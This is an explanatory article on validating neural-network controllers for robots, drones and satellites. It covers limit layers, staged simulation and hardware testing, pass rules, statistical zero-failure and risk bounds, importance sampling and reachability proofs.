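# Testing learned controllers under real operating limits before they run on hardware

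## What is tested, against which limits, and for how long

A learned controller is a program, usually a neural network, that turns sensor readings into commands for a machine and gets its behaviour from training rather than from a programmer. Machine-learning researchers call it a policy. Engineers use learned controllers to make humanoid robots walk, to fly quadrotors and to turn small satellites. Before a newly trained controller, the candidate, may drive the real machine, engineers run it on a simulated machine or in a dry run on real sensor data, often for a fixed time and under the limits that will apply in service. In many cases another controller, the incumbent, already does the job, and engineers need to determine whether the candidate can safely replace it.

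### The control loop

A controller repeatedly reads the sensors, computes a command and sends it, and each pass through this loop is called a tick. OpenVINO's *Runtime*, a documentation page for software that runs trained policies on robots, shows the loop as a short program. On each tick, the program checks whether someone has requested a stop or the set time has run out. It then reads the robot's state and the camera frames, gets one action from the policy, passes that action through a hook where other code may change it, sends the result to the robot and sleeps until the next tick. The sample settings are 30 ticks a second for 60 seconds, or 1,800 ticks in total. A stop takes effect only between ticks, so if the operator requests one while the policy is computing, the robot still receives the command from that tick.

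Brunke, Greeff and colleagues (2021), in *Safe Learning in Robotics*, a review that brings control theory and reinforcement learning into one notation, write the machine as

x(k+1) = f(x(k), u(k), w(k))

where k counts ticks, x is the state of the machine (positions, speeds, temperatures), u is the command and w is a random disturbance. The controller supplies u(k) from x(k). One test from a chosen starting state x(0) is a run, and the number of ticks in a run is its horizon, though a run ends sooner if the controller fails.

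The loop in the equation is closed because the command u(k) helps determine x(k+1), the controller's next input. A slightly wrong command at one tick therefore changes the input at the next, and errors can compound. Replaying recorded sensor data into a controller and checking its outputs is a different and much easier test, because the controller's commands don't affect its later inputs.

In a hand-written controller, a reviewer can find and test the line that slows an arm near its end stop, but a network has no such line, so engineers have to test the whole controller. *G1 Whole-Body Motion Tracking on Hardware*, a guide from UniLab, a software framework for training robot controllers in simulation, describes putting a policy on a humanoid robot with 29 joints. The network takes at least 154 numbers per tick, including joint angles, joint speeds, gyroscope readings and its own previous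 output, and returns 29 joint targets. It returns targets for any input of the right length, so if someone swaps two joints in the wiring, no error appears. UniLab's *Sim-to-Real Troubleshooting* lists swapped joints first among the usual causes when a robot walks in simulation but falls at once on hardware, followed by wrong units and a mismatched input layout. Because all three faults lie outside the network, UniLab's *Sim-to-Real Overview* defines a deployable policy as the exported network plus the exact conventions for its inputs and outputs. Engineers have to test that package, and the ordinary way to find out what it does in a given state is to put it in that state.

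### The limits and the layer that enforces them

Production limits are the bounds that apply in service to the size of a command, its change from one tick to the next, the state of the machine, and the controller's computing time. For the Franka Research 3, a seven-joint robot arm, the manufacturer publishes figures for each. According to Franka Robotics' *Control Interface Specification and Robot Limits*, the first joint may turn 2.90 radians either way, at up to 2.62 radians a second. Its torque limit is 87 newton metres, and the commanded torque may change by at most 1,000 newton metres per second, or 1 newton metre per tick, since the arm takes a command every millisecond. Breaking any condition that the specification marks as necessary aborts the motion. According to Franka Robotics' *libfranka*, the manual for the arm's programming library, the user's own code has roughly 300 microseconds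 of each millisecond to run.

Some of these limits move with the state. The permitted speed of a joint shrinks as the joint nears its stop. For the first joint turning towards its upper stop at 2.9007 radians, the formula is

v_max(q) = min(2.62, max(0, −0.6599 + √(2 · 6.0 · (2.9007 − q))))

At q = 2.5 radians the speed limit is 1.53 radians a second, and it falls to zero about 0.036 radians before the stop. A speed allowed in mid-range can therefore be a violation near the stop, and runs that stay in mid-range never test this tighter limit.

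The software or hardware that enforces the limits sits between the controller and the actuators, and the name for it here is the limit layer. Whenever it alters, rejects or replaces a command, that is an intervention. UniLab's *Hardware Safety Layers* is a checklist for building one. It asks for seven components:

- a schema check, which rejects a command of the wrong shape or number type, or with infinite or undefined values in it
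- a range clamp, which pulls each joint target back inside that joint's limits
- a check on the change since the last tick, which either rejects or clamps
- a rate limit, which works on the command after the clamp
- a watchdog, which holds the last safe target or goes to a safe state when no fresh command arrives in time
- a pose monitor, which raises a fault when the body rolls or pitches too far
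- an operator's stop button, which cuts the torque at once in any state

UniLab calls for three tests of this layer before anyone connects the policy to it: injecting an undefined value to check that the layer rejects it, injecting an out-of-range target to check that the layer clamps it, and cutting the policy's feed mid-run to check that the robot goes to its safe state. These are good tests, but they cover only the layer and don't show how the policy behaves when a clamp keeps changing its commands.

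The stop button leaves the robot limp, which would be unsafe for an aircraft in flight. An aircraft instead needs a safety trip, which disconnects the controller and hands over to a trusted one or to a pilot. *Safe Exploration in Continuous Action Spaces* (Dalal, Dvijotham and colleagues, 2018) describes this arrangement as common in production systems, where a conservative, inefficient policy takes over from the efficient one when a warning flag is raised.

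Their own proposal is a filter, which is subtler than a clamp. A clamp looks at the command by itself, while the filter looks one tick ahead. Let c be some quantity that must stay below a limit C, say a temperature, and let a be the command that the controller asks for. The filter predicts the next value as c + g·a, where a small network trained on logged data supplies the slope g for the current state. It then looks for the smallest change to a that keeps the prediction at or below C. If no more than one limit binds at a time, the answer is a formula:

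λ = max(0, (g·a + c − C) / (g·g)), and the corrected command is a − λg

When the prediction is below the limit, λ is zero and the filter leaves the command unchanged. Otherwise, the filter subtracts just enough from the command to bring the prediction down to the limit. Dalal and colleagues report no violations in simulated tasks, even while the controller was still learning. The protection is limited by the accuracy of the straight-line prediction, which covers only the next tick.

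Rejection is the stricter choice. PickNik's *Connect a VLA Policy to the ExecutePolicy Behavior* documents a runtime for robot policies that output a batch of future actions at a time. The runtime checks points along the batch against position, velocity and acceleration limits and against known obstacles, and it rejects the whole batch if any point fails. PickNik acknowledges that the check covers only sampled points, so a brief overspeed between two of them can go undetected. It also acknowledges that the runtime only clamps commands to a simple gripper, so the policy can open the gripper while the robot is holding something.

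It can make sense to run the first tests without the limit layer. libfranka contains a low-pass filter and a rate limiter, and Franka Robotics strongly recommends switching both off when first testing a new control loop. Both are meant to handle lost network packets, and smoothing a jerky command can itself make the arm unstable. The manual describes the rate limiter as on by default, but a later changelog on the documentation site of ROS, the Robot Operating System, records a change to off by default. Two laboratories testing the same candidate on the same arm may therefore be using different limit layers without knowing it, if their library versions differ.

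### From simulation to the first live run

Tests usually go through stages, and at each stage something real takes the place of something simulated.

| Stage | Control computer | Sensors and actuators | The machine's motion | Who drives |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Simulation | ordinary computer | simulated | simulated | the candidate |
| Second simulator | ordinary computer, sometimes with the service interface | simulated | simulated by different physics code | the candidate |
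| Hardware-in-the-loop | real | simulated, or some of them real | simulated | the candidate |
| Shadow running | real | real | real | the incumbent |
| Supervised live run | real | real | real | the candidate, with a person ready to stop it |

*A Practical Framework for Incremental Testing and Technology Maturation of Spacecraft Autonomy (2026)* describes testing a small satellite's neural-network controller through most of this sequence. The team trained the network on a textbook model of motion in space and used the same model for stress tests. They then tested it in a more detailed simulation of the actual vehicle in a second program, Basilisk. Next, they ran the controller on the real spacecraft processor, connected to a separate computer running the simulation. They then added a duplicate of one of the satellite's circuit boards between the two, so that commands passed through the satellite's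 own attitude control system before reaching the simulation. After these tests, the controller flew on the satellite. The team skipped a stage that would have simulated cameras and other perception because the tests involved none.

A network can learn to exploit quirks of its training simulator that no real machine shares, and testing it in a second simulator can expose this. *E2E-Fly (2026)*, a system for training quadrotor policies, moves each policy unchanged from its training simulator, VisFly, to another called AirSim, and then to hardware-in-the-loop testing. *Booster Lab (2026)* does the same for humanoid robots with two further simulators, and runs the last one with the robot model and interface used in the real deployment. *UniLab (2026)*, the paper behind the framework, transfers policies between two simulators in both directions without retraining, with 100 runs for each combination.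 Two simulators can still share a mistake, so measuring the simulation gap, the difference between what a simulator predicts and what the machine does, requires real hardware.

Hardware-in-the-loop testing is the first stage to include real hardware. *A Step-by-Step Guide to Creating a Robust Autonomous Drone Testing Pipeline (2025)* uses the real flight controller and onboard computer in a simulated world, mainly to measure delays, check that the parts can communicate and see how the system recovers from hardware faults. *Real-time Testing of Satellite Attitude Control With a Reaction Wheel Hardware-In-the-Loop Platform (2025)* divides the stage into smaller steps. Everything starts as a model on one computer. The controller then moves to a small embedded computer, and over three more steps the engineers add real reaction wheels (the spinning wheels that turn a satellite) and their motor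 drivers. At every step they compare the new part with the model it replaces, which is slow but tells them which part to suspect when the behaviour changes.

In shadow running, the candidate controller receives live sensor data while software records its commands without carrying them out. *A packet-level digital hardware twin for commissioning megahertz diagnostic edge AI (2026)* plans a closely related test for DIII-D, a tokamak, which is a ring-shaped machine that holds hot plasma in magnetic fields. The new signal path is to run first on the machine's real network "without actuator authority", and only afterwards in a control experiment. This stage uses the real system but does not test the candidate in closed loop, because the machine is still responding to the incumbent controller.

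Short live runs come last. UniLab's guide for the humanoid has four steps. First, the robot hangs from a gantry with its motors off while the policy computes. This is a small-scale version of shadow running, and UniLab says wiring mistakes are easiest to find at this stage. Next, the motors come on with an operator ready to catch the robot. The robot then moves at half speed on the gantry, and finally at full speed without it. Even these runs can reveal small differences from simulation. PickNik mentions a run that aborts only on hardware. During a pause, the real arm drifts slowly off its commanded position until it exceeds the tolerance, while the simulated arm stays perfectly still.

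### The pass rule

Each stage needs a rule, set before testing, for what counts as a pass. The rule must specify the horizon, the number of runs, the scenario distribution (the range and frequency of starting states and disturbances from which testers draw the runs), and the violations and interventions it permits.

What a reported success means depends on how the test defines it. PickNik's sample task runs for 300 steps of 0.1 seconds each, and after those 30 seconds the software stops and reports success whether or not the robot has finished the task. The *UniLab* paper counts a run as a success if it reaches the end without early termination. It separately reports how far the joints strayed from the intended motion, which matters because a robot can stay upright for the whole run and still track the motion badly.

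Test scenarios tend to be easier than the conditions controllers face in deployment. UniLab lists one example among its common failure modes: a simulator resets the robot to a stable pose before each run, while a deployed policy takes over from whatever state the previous controller left the robot in.

Brunke and colleagues distinguish three levels of constraint. A hard constraint holds at every tick. A probabilistic constraint holds with at least some probability p. A soft constraint only discourages violations, for instance through a penalty or a cap on the expected total over a run. The probabilistic level is easy to misread because their definition applies p to each tick separately, not to the whole run. With p = 0.999 and a horizon of 1,000 ticks, only about 37 per cent of runs would be free of violations if violations were independent. A cap on the expected total can be met even when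 one run is terrible, as long as enough others have no violations, unless the cap is zero. *DexDICE (2026)*, a method that learns from one set of safe demonstrations and another of skilled ones, relies on this exception. If the violation assigned to an action can never be negative and the average must be zero, then every action the controller can take must have zero violation, which makes the limit on the average a hard constraint.

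Permitted interventions are the easiest part to forget. PickNik's runtime can clamp the joints of a robot hand instead of rejecting the batch. For positions well past a limit, it prints only one warning per run, so one warning could mean a single clamped command or hundreds.

### A candidate that passes the wrong tests

A simple machine that shows the problem has a state of one number, x, which should stay near zero. It follows x(next) = x + u, where the command u cannot exceed 1 in size. The incumbent controller uses u = −0.5x, which halves x at every tick, and in service it keeps x within 0.3 of zero. The candidate uses u = −2.2x, which pushes in the right direction but much too hard. It gives x(next) = x − 2.2x = −1.2x, so at every tick x changes sign and its size grows by a fifth.

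Shadow running does not reveal this because the incumbent controls the system and x stays within 0.3, so the candidate never commands more than 2.2 × 0.3 = 0.66. Every recorded command is within the limit, and the candidate passes.

In closed loop from x = 0.3, with a clamp at 1, the record looks like this:

| Tick | x before | Candidate asks for | Carried out | x after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.30 | −0.66 | −0.66 | −0.36 |
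| 2 | −0.36 | 0.79 | 0.79 | 0.43 |
| 3 | 0.43 | −0.95 | −0.95 | −0.52 |
| 4 | −0.52 | 1.14 | 1.00 | 0.48 |
| 5 | 0.48 | −1.06 | −1.00 | −0.52 |
| 6 | −0.52 | 1.14 | 1.00 | 0.48 |

A three-tick run passes and a four-tick run fails, if the rule checks the candidate's requested command. The run length needed to expose the failure also depends on the starting state. The first illegal request comes at tick 10 from x = 0.1 and at tick 22 from x = 0.01. A tester who uses only short runs from starting states near zero will therefore approve this controller every time.

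From tick 4 on, the clamp changes every command, and x settles into a permanent swing between about −0.52 and 0.48. Suppose the state limit is 0.6. With the clamp on, any x that starts within that limit stays there, so a test that checks only x will pass at any horizon. The clamp also keeps every executed command within its limits. But the actuator goes from full command in one direction to full command in the other on every tick, which would soon wreck a real one. A limit on how much the command can change per tick would have caught this.

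The same candidate behaves differently under other limit layers. If the layer rejects the illegal request at tick 4 and sends zero instead, x stays at −0.52 and the candidate keeps repeating the rejected request. If the layer holds the last accepted command, −0.95, x moves to −1.47, then −2.42, and keeps falling. Holding the last command is sensible on a robot whose commands are joint positions, because the robot stays still, but here the command is a push, so x keeps moving. A filter of the kind Dalal and colleagues propose, set to keep x between −0.5 and 0.5, trims every request of 1.1 to 1, and x swings between those limits. The candidate therefore needs to be tested with the same layer it will use in service, and the result applies only to that combination.

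The difference between the third and fourth columns of the table reveals the candidate's fault in all these cases, so a test must log both what the controller commanded and what the machine carried out. UniLab's *Latency Budget* calls for logging the command vector before and after clamping and smoothing at every tick, along with time stamps for the sensor readings, the policy's output and the sending of the command. Franka Robotics gives similar advice because, when a packet is lost, the arm extrapolates from earlier commands and carries out one that the controller never sent. A user can detect this by comparing the last command sent with the value returned in the robot's next state message. With both columns logged, a rule that permits no interventions fails the candidate at tick 4.

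## What a fixed number of clean runs proves

Suppose a candidate completes all N runs of its test without a violation, meaning any event that the pass rule forbids. The testers want to know how often it would fail if they kept going. An exact answer exists, but it holds only under conditions that are easy to break when testing controllers.

### The zero-failure bound

Let p be the chance that a run from the scenario distribution ends in a violation. If the runs are independent, all N of them are clean with probability (1 − p)^N, which falls quickly as p grows. At p = 0.1, for example, 59 clean runs in a row would happen about twice in a thousand attempts, so testers who see 59 clean runs can reasonably dismiss the idea that the candidate fails one run in ten. To make this a rule, they choose a small error rate d and find the p at which a clean record has probability exactly d:

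(1 − p)^N = d, so p = 1 − d^(1/N)

After N clean runs, the chance of a violation per run is at most 1 − d^(1/N), with confidence 1 − d. At 95 per cent confidence, it takes 59 clean runs to lower this bound to 5 per cent, 299 to lower it to 1 per cent and 2,995 to lower it to 0.1 per cent. The bound at this confidence level is roughly 3/N, because −ln 0.05 is close to 3.

The 95 per cent describes the test procedure. A candidate whose true failure rate is above the bound will produce a clean record less than 5 per cent of the time. The 95 per cent is not the probability that this particular candidate's failure rate is within the bound, which would also depend on how reliable candidates usually are.

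Vincent, Feldman and Schwager (2024), in *Guarantees on Robot System Performance Using Stochastic Simulation Rollouts*, give the general version of this bound, which also covers tests with failures. If k of N runs fail, the bound is the largest failure probability p at which k or fewer failures would still have probability d or more. One failure in 59 runs raises the bound from 5 to 7.8 per cent. A tester who wants to show 5 per cent and tolerate one failure needs 93 runs. The tester has to choose that number before the test starts, because extending the test from 59 to 93 runs after seeing a failure gives the candidate two chances to pass.

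The formula doesn't depend on the machine, so a 20-joint robot hand needs no more runs than a cart on a rail. This makes the bound attractive for neural networks. One team has built statistical verification into the training and deployment of a quadrotor controller.

The proof holds only if the runs are independent and the candidate stays frozen. The runs are not independent if the simulator carries something over from one run to the next, or if 2,995 runs share ten random seeds and so repeat the same ten runs. A change to the weights, the input conventions or the limit layer makes a new candidate, and the count restarts at zero.

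Littlewood and Strigini (1993), in *Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems*, argue against making an exception for a small repair to ordinary software, because a repair can introduce a new fault and only a long clean period afterwards gives confidence that it didn't. A toy experiment by He, Tian and colleagues (2026), in *Policy-Level Recursive Self-Improvement for Embodied AI with a Criticality World Model*, suggests that retraining a network is riskier. They trained the same small classifier on two data sets of equal size, one with varied ordinary cases and one with varied exceptions. The second set raised accuracy from 45.4 to 77.2 per cent on nine exception regions absent from the first, but lowered accuracy on ordinary cases from 92.4 to 70.8 per cent.

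The bound also applies only to the scenario distribution used in the test. Suppose wet floors make up 1 per cent of test runs and 10 per cent of runs in service, and the candidate fails only on wet floors. Its failure rate in service is then ten times the rate in the test, and a bound of 0.1 per cent becomes 1 per cent. If the test includes no wet floors, the bound does not cover failures on them.

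### Runs, ticks and hours of service

At 50 ticks a second, a run of 1,000 ticks lasts 20 seconds, so 2,995 runs take about 16.6 hours of simulated time and contain almost 3 million ticks. Letting the simulator run for 16.6 hours without a reset and counting each tick as a trial would seem to give the same result, since 3 divided by 3 million is one violation per million ticks, or 0.1 per cent per 1,000 ticks.

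But ticks are not independent trials. A walking robot barely moves in a fiftieth of a second, so each state largely determines the next, and a robot in a steady gait repeats the same states. The unbroken run also has only one starting state. A candidate that falls from 5 per cent of starting states and walks indefinitely from the rest would pass the unbroken run 95 per cent of the time, but would almost never get through 2,995 separate runs. For this reason Vincent and colleagues treat the whole run as one sample, however many ticks it has.

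A low bound on the violation rate per run can look more reassuring than it is, because a controller in service operates for much longer than one run. An eight-hour shift is as long as 1,440 runs of 20 seconds. If the candidate controller violates a limit in 0.1 per cent of runs, and each 20-second stretch of the shift behaves like an independent run, the chance of at least one violation per shift is 1 − 0.999^1440, or about 76 per cent.

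| Clean 20-second runs | Bound per run, at 95% confidence | Simulated time | Chance of a violation per shift that the bound still allows |
|---|---|---|---|
| 59 | 5% | 20 minutes | practically 100% |
| 299 | 1% | 1 hour 40 minutes | practically 100% |
| 2,995 | 0.1% | 16.6 hours | 76% |
| 29,956 | 0.01% | 166 hours | 13% |
| about 429,000 | 0.0007% | 2,385 hours | 1% |

The last column gives the worst case that the test has not ruled out, and the candidate may be much better. Littlewood and Strigini offer a best guess instead. They assume that failures come at a constant but unknown rate and that the observer starts with no opinion about it. After t₀ hours without failure, the chance of lasting another t hours is then

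t₀ / (t₀ + t)

After 16.6 clean hours, the chance of completing an eight-hour shift without a violation is 16.6/24.6, or about 68 per cent, and the chance of lasting another 16.6 hours is 50 per cent. Even on the more favourable calculation, roughly one shift in three would include a violation.

Testers could also make each run a whole shift. They would need 299 clean runs to show that the chance of a violation per shift is at most 1 per cent. That would take 2,392 hours, almost the same time as the 429,000 short runs in the last row. The long runs cover far fewer starting states, but they match how the machine will work and do not require assuming that a shift is a string of independent 20-second pieces.

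### Faults that take time to appear

That assumption matters most for faults that build up slowly. Take a motor that warms under steady load towards 80 degrees above room temperature, with a rise after t minutes of

80 · (1 − e^(−t/20))

Suppose the motor's drive shuts down at 60 degrees above room temperature, which the motor reaches after about 28 minutes. In a 20-second run from cold, it warms by only 1.3 degrees. A candidate that works the motor this hard will pass 2,995 of these runs, or even 3 million, but it will stop the robot in the first half hour of every shift. The bound is still correct because it applies only to the failure rate of 20-second runs that start with a cold motor, which is zero.

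The same thing happens with a gyroscope whose reading drifts, or with software that adds a small rounding error to a running total at every tick. Investigators have traced accidents to such faults in systems that had passed their tests. The unstable toy controller in the previous section was a small example, because it took 22 ticks from x = 0.01 to make its first illegal request.

One remedy is to make each run longer than the slowest expected fault takes to appear. Another is to start short runs from states that occur late in service, with hot motors and a drifted gyroscope. Ricky Butler and George Finelli, two NASA engineers, describe essentially this second method in *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software* (1993). They note that if the failure rate changes over a mission, testers must start tests from random states belonging to each time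 of interest, which takes more testing than a constant rate does. This method covers only the slow variables that the testers thought of. If the simulator doesn't model motor temperature, even longer runs won't reveal faults caused by hot motors.

### How bad a run gets

Counting runs as clean or failed discards a lot of information. A robot that strays from its path by a centimetre and one that strays by half a metre may both count as clean. Testers can instead score every run on a measure such as total tracking error or the number of interventions, and bound a summary statistic of that measure.

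The expected cost is the average over all possible runs. The value at risk at level τ is the cost that a fraction τ of runs do not exceed. The conditional value at risk is the average cost of the worst 1 − τ of runs. If 95 runs in 100 cost 1 and the other five cost 100, the expected cost is 5.95. At the 95 per cent level, the value at risk is 1 and the conditional value at risk is 100. The value at risk can therefore be low even when one run in twenty has a very high cost.

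Vincent and colleagues give a finite-sample bound for each of these, which holds for the actual number of runs and not only in the limit of infinitely many. For value at risk, testers sort the N costs and take the k-th smallest, where k is the smallest rank for which a binomial count with N trials and success probability τ is at most k − 1 with probability at least 1 − d. With 59 runs, and τ and 1 − d both at 95 per cent, k is 59, so the bound is the highest cost in the test. This is the zero-failure bound in another form. With 100 runs, the bound is the second-highest cost.

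The other two bounds need a ceiling on the cost, because otherwise a very rare and enormous cost, absent from the test, could push the true average up without limit. The bound on expected cost uses the margin

ε = √(−ln d / (2N))

The bound on average cost moves a share ε of the weight from the lowest-cost runs to the cost ceiling. Suppose the ceiling is 100 and all of 100 runs have a cost of exactly 10. At 95 per cent confidence, ε is 0.122 and the bound is 21, about twice the average in the test. The same adjustment, applied within the worst 1 − τ of runs, gives a bound on conditional value at risk. When τ and the confidence level are both 95 per cent, testers need 600 runs before that bound can drop below the ceiling, ten times as many as for value at risk.

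Vincent and colleagues checked the bounds on simulated walking and swimming robots. They calculated each bound from batches of 100 runs, allowed an error rate of 20 per cent, and repeated each calculation 1,000 times. The bounds held at least 80 per cent of the time, as required. Those on value at risk and failure probability were tight, while the other two were somewhat loose.

### Choosing among many candidates

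Training produces many versions of a controller, and engineers often test several and keep the best, which weakens the result. A candidate that fails 5 per cent of its runs has a 4.8 per cent chance of passing a 59-run test. If engineers test 20 such candidates, the chance that at least one passes is about 63 per cent, and they then deploy it with a certificate of apparent 95 per cent confidence.

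Vincent and colleagues illustrate this with 100 identical policies. Someone tests each policy with fresh runs and picks the one with the lowest bound. The policies are identical, so the chosen one has the lowest bound only because its runs were the luckiest, and that bound will be too low.

The correction is to test each candidate more strictly. If there are m candidates and the final bound should hold with confidence 1 − d, each separate bound needs the smaller error rate

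1 − (1 − d)^(1/m)

For 20 candidates and d = 0.05, this is 0.26 per cent, and each candidate needs 117 runs instead of 59. The number rises slowly after that, to 193 runs each for 1,000 candidates. Testing all the candidates on the same random seeds calls for a slightly stricter correction, because the results are then no longer independent.

In their example, a simulated robot hand turns an egg whose density and friction the simulator draws at random. They prepared 20 fixed sequences of commands, ran each one 30 times, and chose the sequence with the lowest bound on value at risk at the 70 per cent level. The bound was meant to hold 80 per cent of the time. Over 500 repetitions, the uncorrected bound held less often than that, while the corrected bound met the target.

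Engineers can avoid the correction by using the first round only to choose a controller, then running a fresh test on the winner. But if the winner fails and they test the runner-up, they are choosing among candidates again. The count m should include every version that was tested and discarded, though few laboratories are likely to record them all. A machine whose controller is updated indefinitely has no final m, so its operators need an error budget they can spread over an endless series of versions.

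### Why testing cannot show very low failure rates

A failure rate of 0.1 per cent per run would be intolerable for an airliner's flight controls. Littlewood and Strigini cite a civil aviation requirement of fewer than one catastrophic failure in a billion hours. At that rate, 1,000 aircraft flying for 30 years would still have about a one in ten chance of at least one such failure, so the requirement isn't absurdly strict.

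Butler and Finelli calculate how long it would take to test for this kind of reliability. Their example is a one in a billion chance of failure on a ten-hour mission, or an average of 10 billion hours between failures. A test that waits for the first failure would last 1.14 million years on average with one unit, and 114 years with 10,000 units. The zero-failure bound requires 3 billion clean missions, or about 3.4 million years of operation. By Littlewood and Strigini's formula, an even chance of surviving another billion hours requires a billion clean hours.

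Butler and Finelli also rule out the obvious ways to avoid this problem, such as fixing bugs as they appear and extrapolating the improvement. In one experimental program, the failure rate per input fell from 98 per cent after the first repair to under 0.08 per cent after the sixth. They extrapolated that it would reach the required level after 23 repairs, but finding the 23rd bug alone would take about 340,000 years. Littlewood and Strigini explain that improvement slows because the faults that show up most often are found and removed first, so each later fault takes longer to find and removing it improves the program less.

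Another way is to run several versions and let them vote, as one might with separately trained controllers. If three versions each failed once in a million executions and ran once a second for an hour, the probability of their failing together would be about one in 100 million, provided their failures were independent. Without independence, the probability could be as high as about 1 per cent. Testing for failures that coincide so rarely is as hard as the original problem. Butler and Finelli point to an experiment by Knight and Leveson, who ran 27 versions of a program on a million inputs and found far more coinciding failures than independence would predict.

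These arguments date from 1993, and computing has become much cheaper since. A cluster running 10,000 simulated aircraft, each a thousand times faster than real time, would simulate the 3.4 million years in about four months. In their retrospective, *Validation of ultra-high dependability…* (2011), Littlewood and Strigini accept that very long simulated tests had become feasible. They add that other doubts then matter more, such as whether the test equipment works correctly and whether the program that marks each run as passed or failed can be trusted. They also deny having set a numerical limit on what testing can show, although others had credited them with one. The limit depends on the system and the evidence engineers can collect about it.

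When a controller is tested in simulation, the largest doubt is about the simulator. Vincent and colleagues first derive their bounds by assuming that the simulator matches reality exactly, which they concede never holds. They then relax this assumption by letting the real failure probability exceed the simulated one by at most α, which testers add to the bound. If α is 2 per cent, 2,995 clean runs support a claim that the real failure probability is at most 2.1 per cent, and further clean runs could not lower that bound below 2 per cent. To claim at most one in a billion, testers would need α below one in a billion. Measuring α that precisely by comparing simulated missions with real ones would take about as many real missions as testing the failure probability directly.

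I think the infeasibility argument therefore survives cheap simulation, though it has moved from the number of runs to the accuracy of the model.

According to *Software Reliability and the Misuse of Statistics*, the international safety standard IEC 61508 highly recommends probabilistic testing at its most demanding safety level, but also acknowledges that ultra-high reliability is hard to demonstrate that way.

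### Making rare failures less rare

Many controllers need only moderate reliability, but even for them the number of runs is the main obstacle. Suppose a walking controller for a four-legged robot fails in 3.6 of every 10,000 simulated runs. That is one failure in about 2,800 runs, so it would take about 280,000 runs to see the 100 failures needed to estimate the rate to within roughly 10 per cent. The controller's failure rate is well below 0.1 per cent, yet it would fail a test that demands 2,995 clean runs about two times in three.

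Importance sampling reduces the number of runs needed by testing dangerous scenarios more often and correcting for it afterwards. Suppose 1 per cent of runs in service are on wet floors, and the robot falls in 3.6 per cent of those and never on dry floors. Testers make half of the test runs wet. They then count each wet run as 1/50 of a run and each dry run as about 2, which restores the original proportions. A fall now occurs about once in 56 runs instead of once in 2,800, and the weighted fall rate is still 0.036 per cent.

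The difficulty is knowing where the dangerous scenarios are. Dietrich, Krasowski and colleagues (2026), in *Importance Sampling for Statistical Certification of Viable Initial Sets*, first explore the starting states with a statistical model that predicts where runs will fail, and draw a region around the likely failures. They then take a share a of the test runs from that region and the rest from the stated distribution. No run can have a weight above W = 1/(1 − a), so a failure that the exploration missed can still turn up and count. If Z is the weighted average of failures and V its sample variance, the failure probability is, with confidence 1 − d, at most

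Z + √(2V · ln(2/d) / N) + 7W · ln(2/d) / (3(N − 1))

They tried this on a car that has to brake behind another. They computed a set of starting states that should be safe if the car brakes at 8 metres per second squared, then simulated a car that managed only 3, so some of those states led to a collision within the ten-second horizon. The gap between the bound and the true failure probability shrank roughly as 1/N, where N is the number of runs, compared with 1/√N for the plain binomial bound. Halving the gap therefore took about twice as many runs instead of four times as many.

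That gain doesn't help much with a candidate that never fails. With a = 1/2 and no failures, the last term keeps the bound above 0.1 per cent until about 17,200 runs, whereas the zero-failure bound reaches 0.1 per cent after 2,995. The method is useful when the candidate occasionally fails and the testers want to know how often.

Long runs cause another problem if the sampling changes the disturbance at every tick. The weight of a run is then the product of its weights at each tick, as He and colleagues explain. A weight of 1.01 at each of 1,000 ticks gives a run weight of about 21,000, so a single run can dominate the estimate.

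Newer methods generate failures directly with diffusion models, the kind of network behind many image generators. In *Diffusion Models for Safety Validation of Autonomous Driving Systems* (2025), up to 21.34 per cent of the generated sensor-noise patterns led to a collision. In one traffic scenario, an older technique, the cross-entropy method, found too few failures of some types and too many of a rare type. *Diffusion-Based Failure Sampling for Evaluating Safety-Critical Autonomous Systems* (2024) reports that its method matched the true distribution of failures more closely than the baselines did on five problems, the largest with 1,200 dimensions.

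A figure like 21.34 per cent measures how good the search is and does not directly show how often the controller fails in service. To estimate a failure rate from the search results, testers need the importance weights, and *Diffusion-Guided Search via Exponential Tilting (DiffTilt)* (2026) notes that classical importance sampling requires an explicit probability model, which realistic tests of autonomous systems rarely have. Without weights, engineers can still fix the failures a search finds, but they cannot bound the failure rate from a search that finds none. Even a perfectly weighted estimate covers only the simulator's failure rate, so testers still have to add α.

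## Proofs about the controller and bounds on the simulator's error

A candidate that fails from one starting state in 100,000 has about a 97% chance of completing 2,995 test runs without a failure. A proof can rule out such failures because it covers every starting state in a region, including those that random tests miss. It also doesn't need a scenario distribution, because if no state in the region leads to a violation, it doesn't matter how often each one comes up.

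A proof needs equations for everything it covers. *Engineering Reliable Autonomous Systems* (2026), an overview of the field, distinguishes proofs about a network alone from proofs about a controller connected to a machine. A proof about the network might show that no sensor reading within a stated range makes it command more than 87 newton metres. This proof needs no model of the machine, and it holds at every control step while the readings stay in that range. To prove where the machine goes, engineers also need equations for the machine, and the proof is then about the states of that model.

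### Enclosing every reachable state

While a simulated run starts from a single state, reachability analysis starts from a set of states, usually a box that gives each state variable a lower and an upper limit. The first step is to bound the commands the network could send from states in the box. A neuron computes a weighted sum of its inputs and passes it through a simple function, such as one that replaces negative numbers with zero. If every input lies in a known interval, the largest possible sum uses the upper end of the interval for each input with a positive weight and the lower end for each input with a negative weight. The smallest possible sum uses the opposite ends. Repeating this layer by layer gives a range for the command.

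The analysis then puts the box of states and the range of commands into the machine's equations and computes a new box that contains every possible next state. It repeats this for each tick up to the horizon, starting each time from the latest box. If no box touches a forbidden state, no run of the model from the starting box can violate the limit within the horizon. If a box touches one, the result is "unknown", because the boxes also contain states that no run can reach.

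Those extra states are why the enclosure tends to grow with the horizon. In the toy machine from the first section, the next state is x + u, and the incumbent sends u = −0.5x. If x is between −0.3 and 0.3, then u is between −0.15 and 0.15. Adding the two ranges gives −0.45 to 0.45, but the next state is actually between −0.15 and 0.15. The sum is too wide because it includes pairs such as x = 0.3 with u = 0.15, a command the controller sends only at x = −0.3. The enclosure grows by half at every tick. After ten ticks it reaches 17 in each direction, while the true states are all within 0.0003 of zero.

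Verification tools reduce this growth by tracking how the command depends on the state. Suppose a tool shows that a network's output is always within 0.01 of −0.5x. The next state is then 0.5x plus an error of at most 0.01, so a box's half-width goes from r to 0.5r + 0.01 each tick and eventually settles at 0.02. Tools can also cut the starting box into cells and enclose each one separately. With ten cells, even the crude addition gives −0.18 to 0.18 after one tick instead of −0.45 to 0.45. But a machine with 12 state variables would need a trillion cells at ten per variable.

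### Sets that the machine never leaves

A set of states is forward invariant if every state in it leads to a state in the set at the next tick. A machine that starts in the set therefore never leaves it. An invariance proof has to examine only one tick from every state in the set, whatever the horizon. For the incumbent, the states between −0.3 and 0.3 form such a set, since one tick takes them all to between −0.15 and 0.15.

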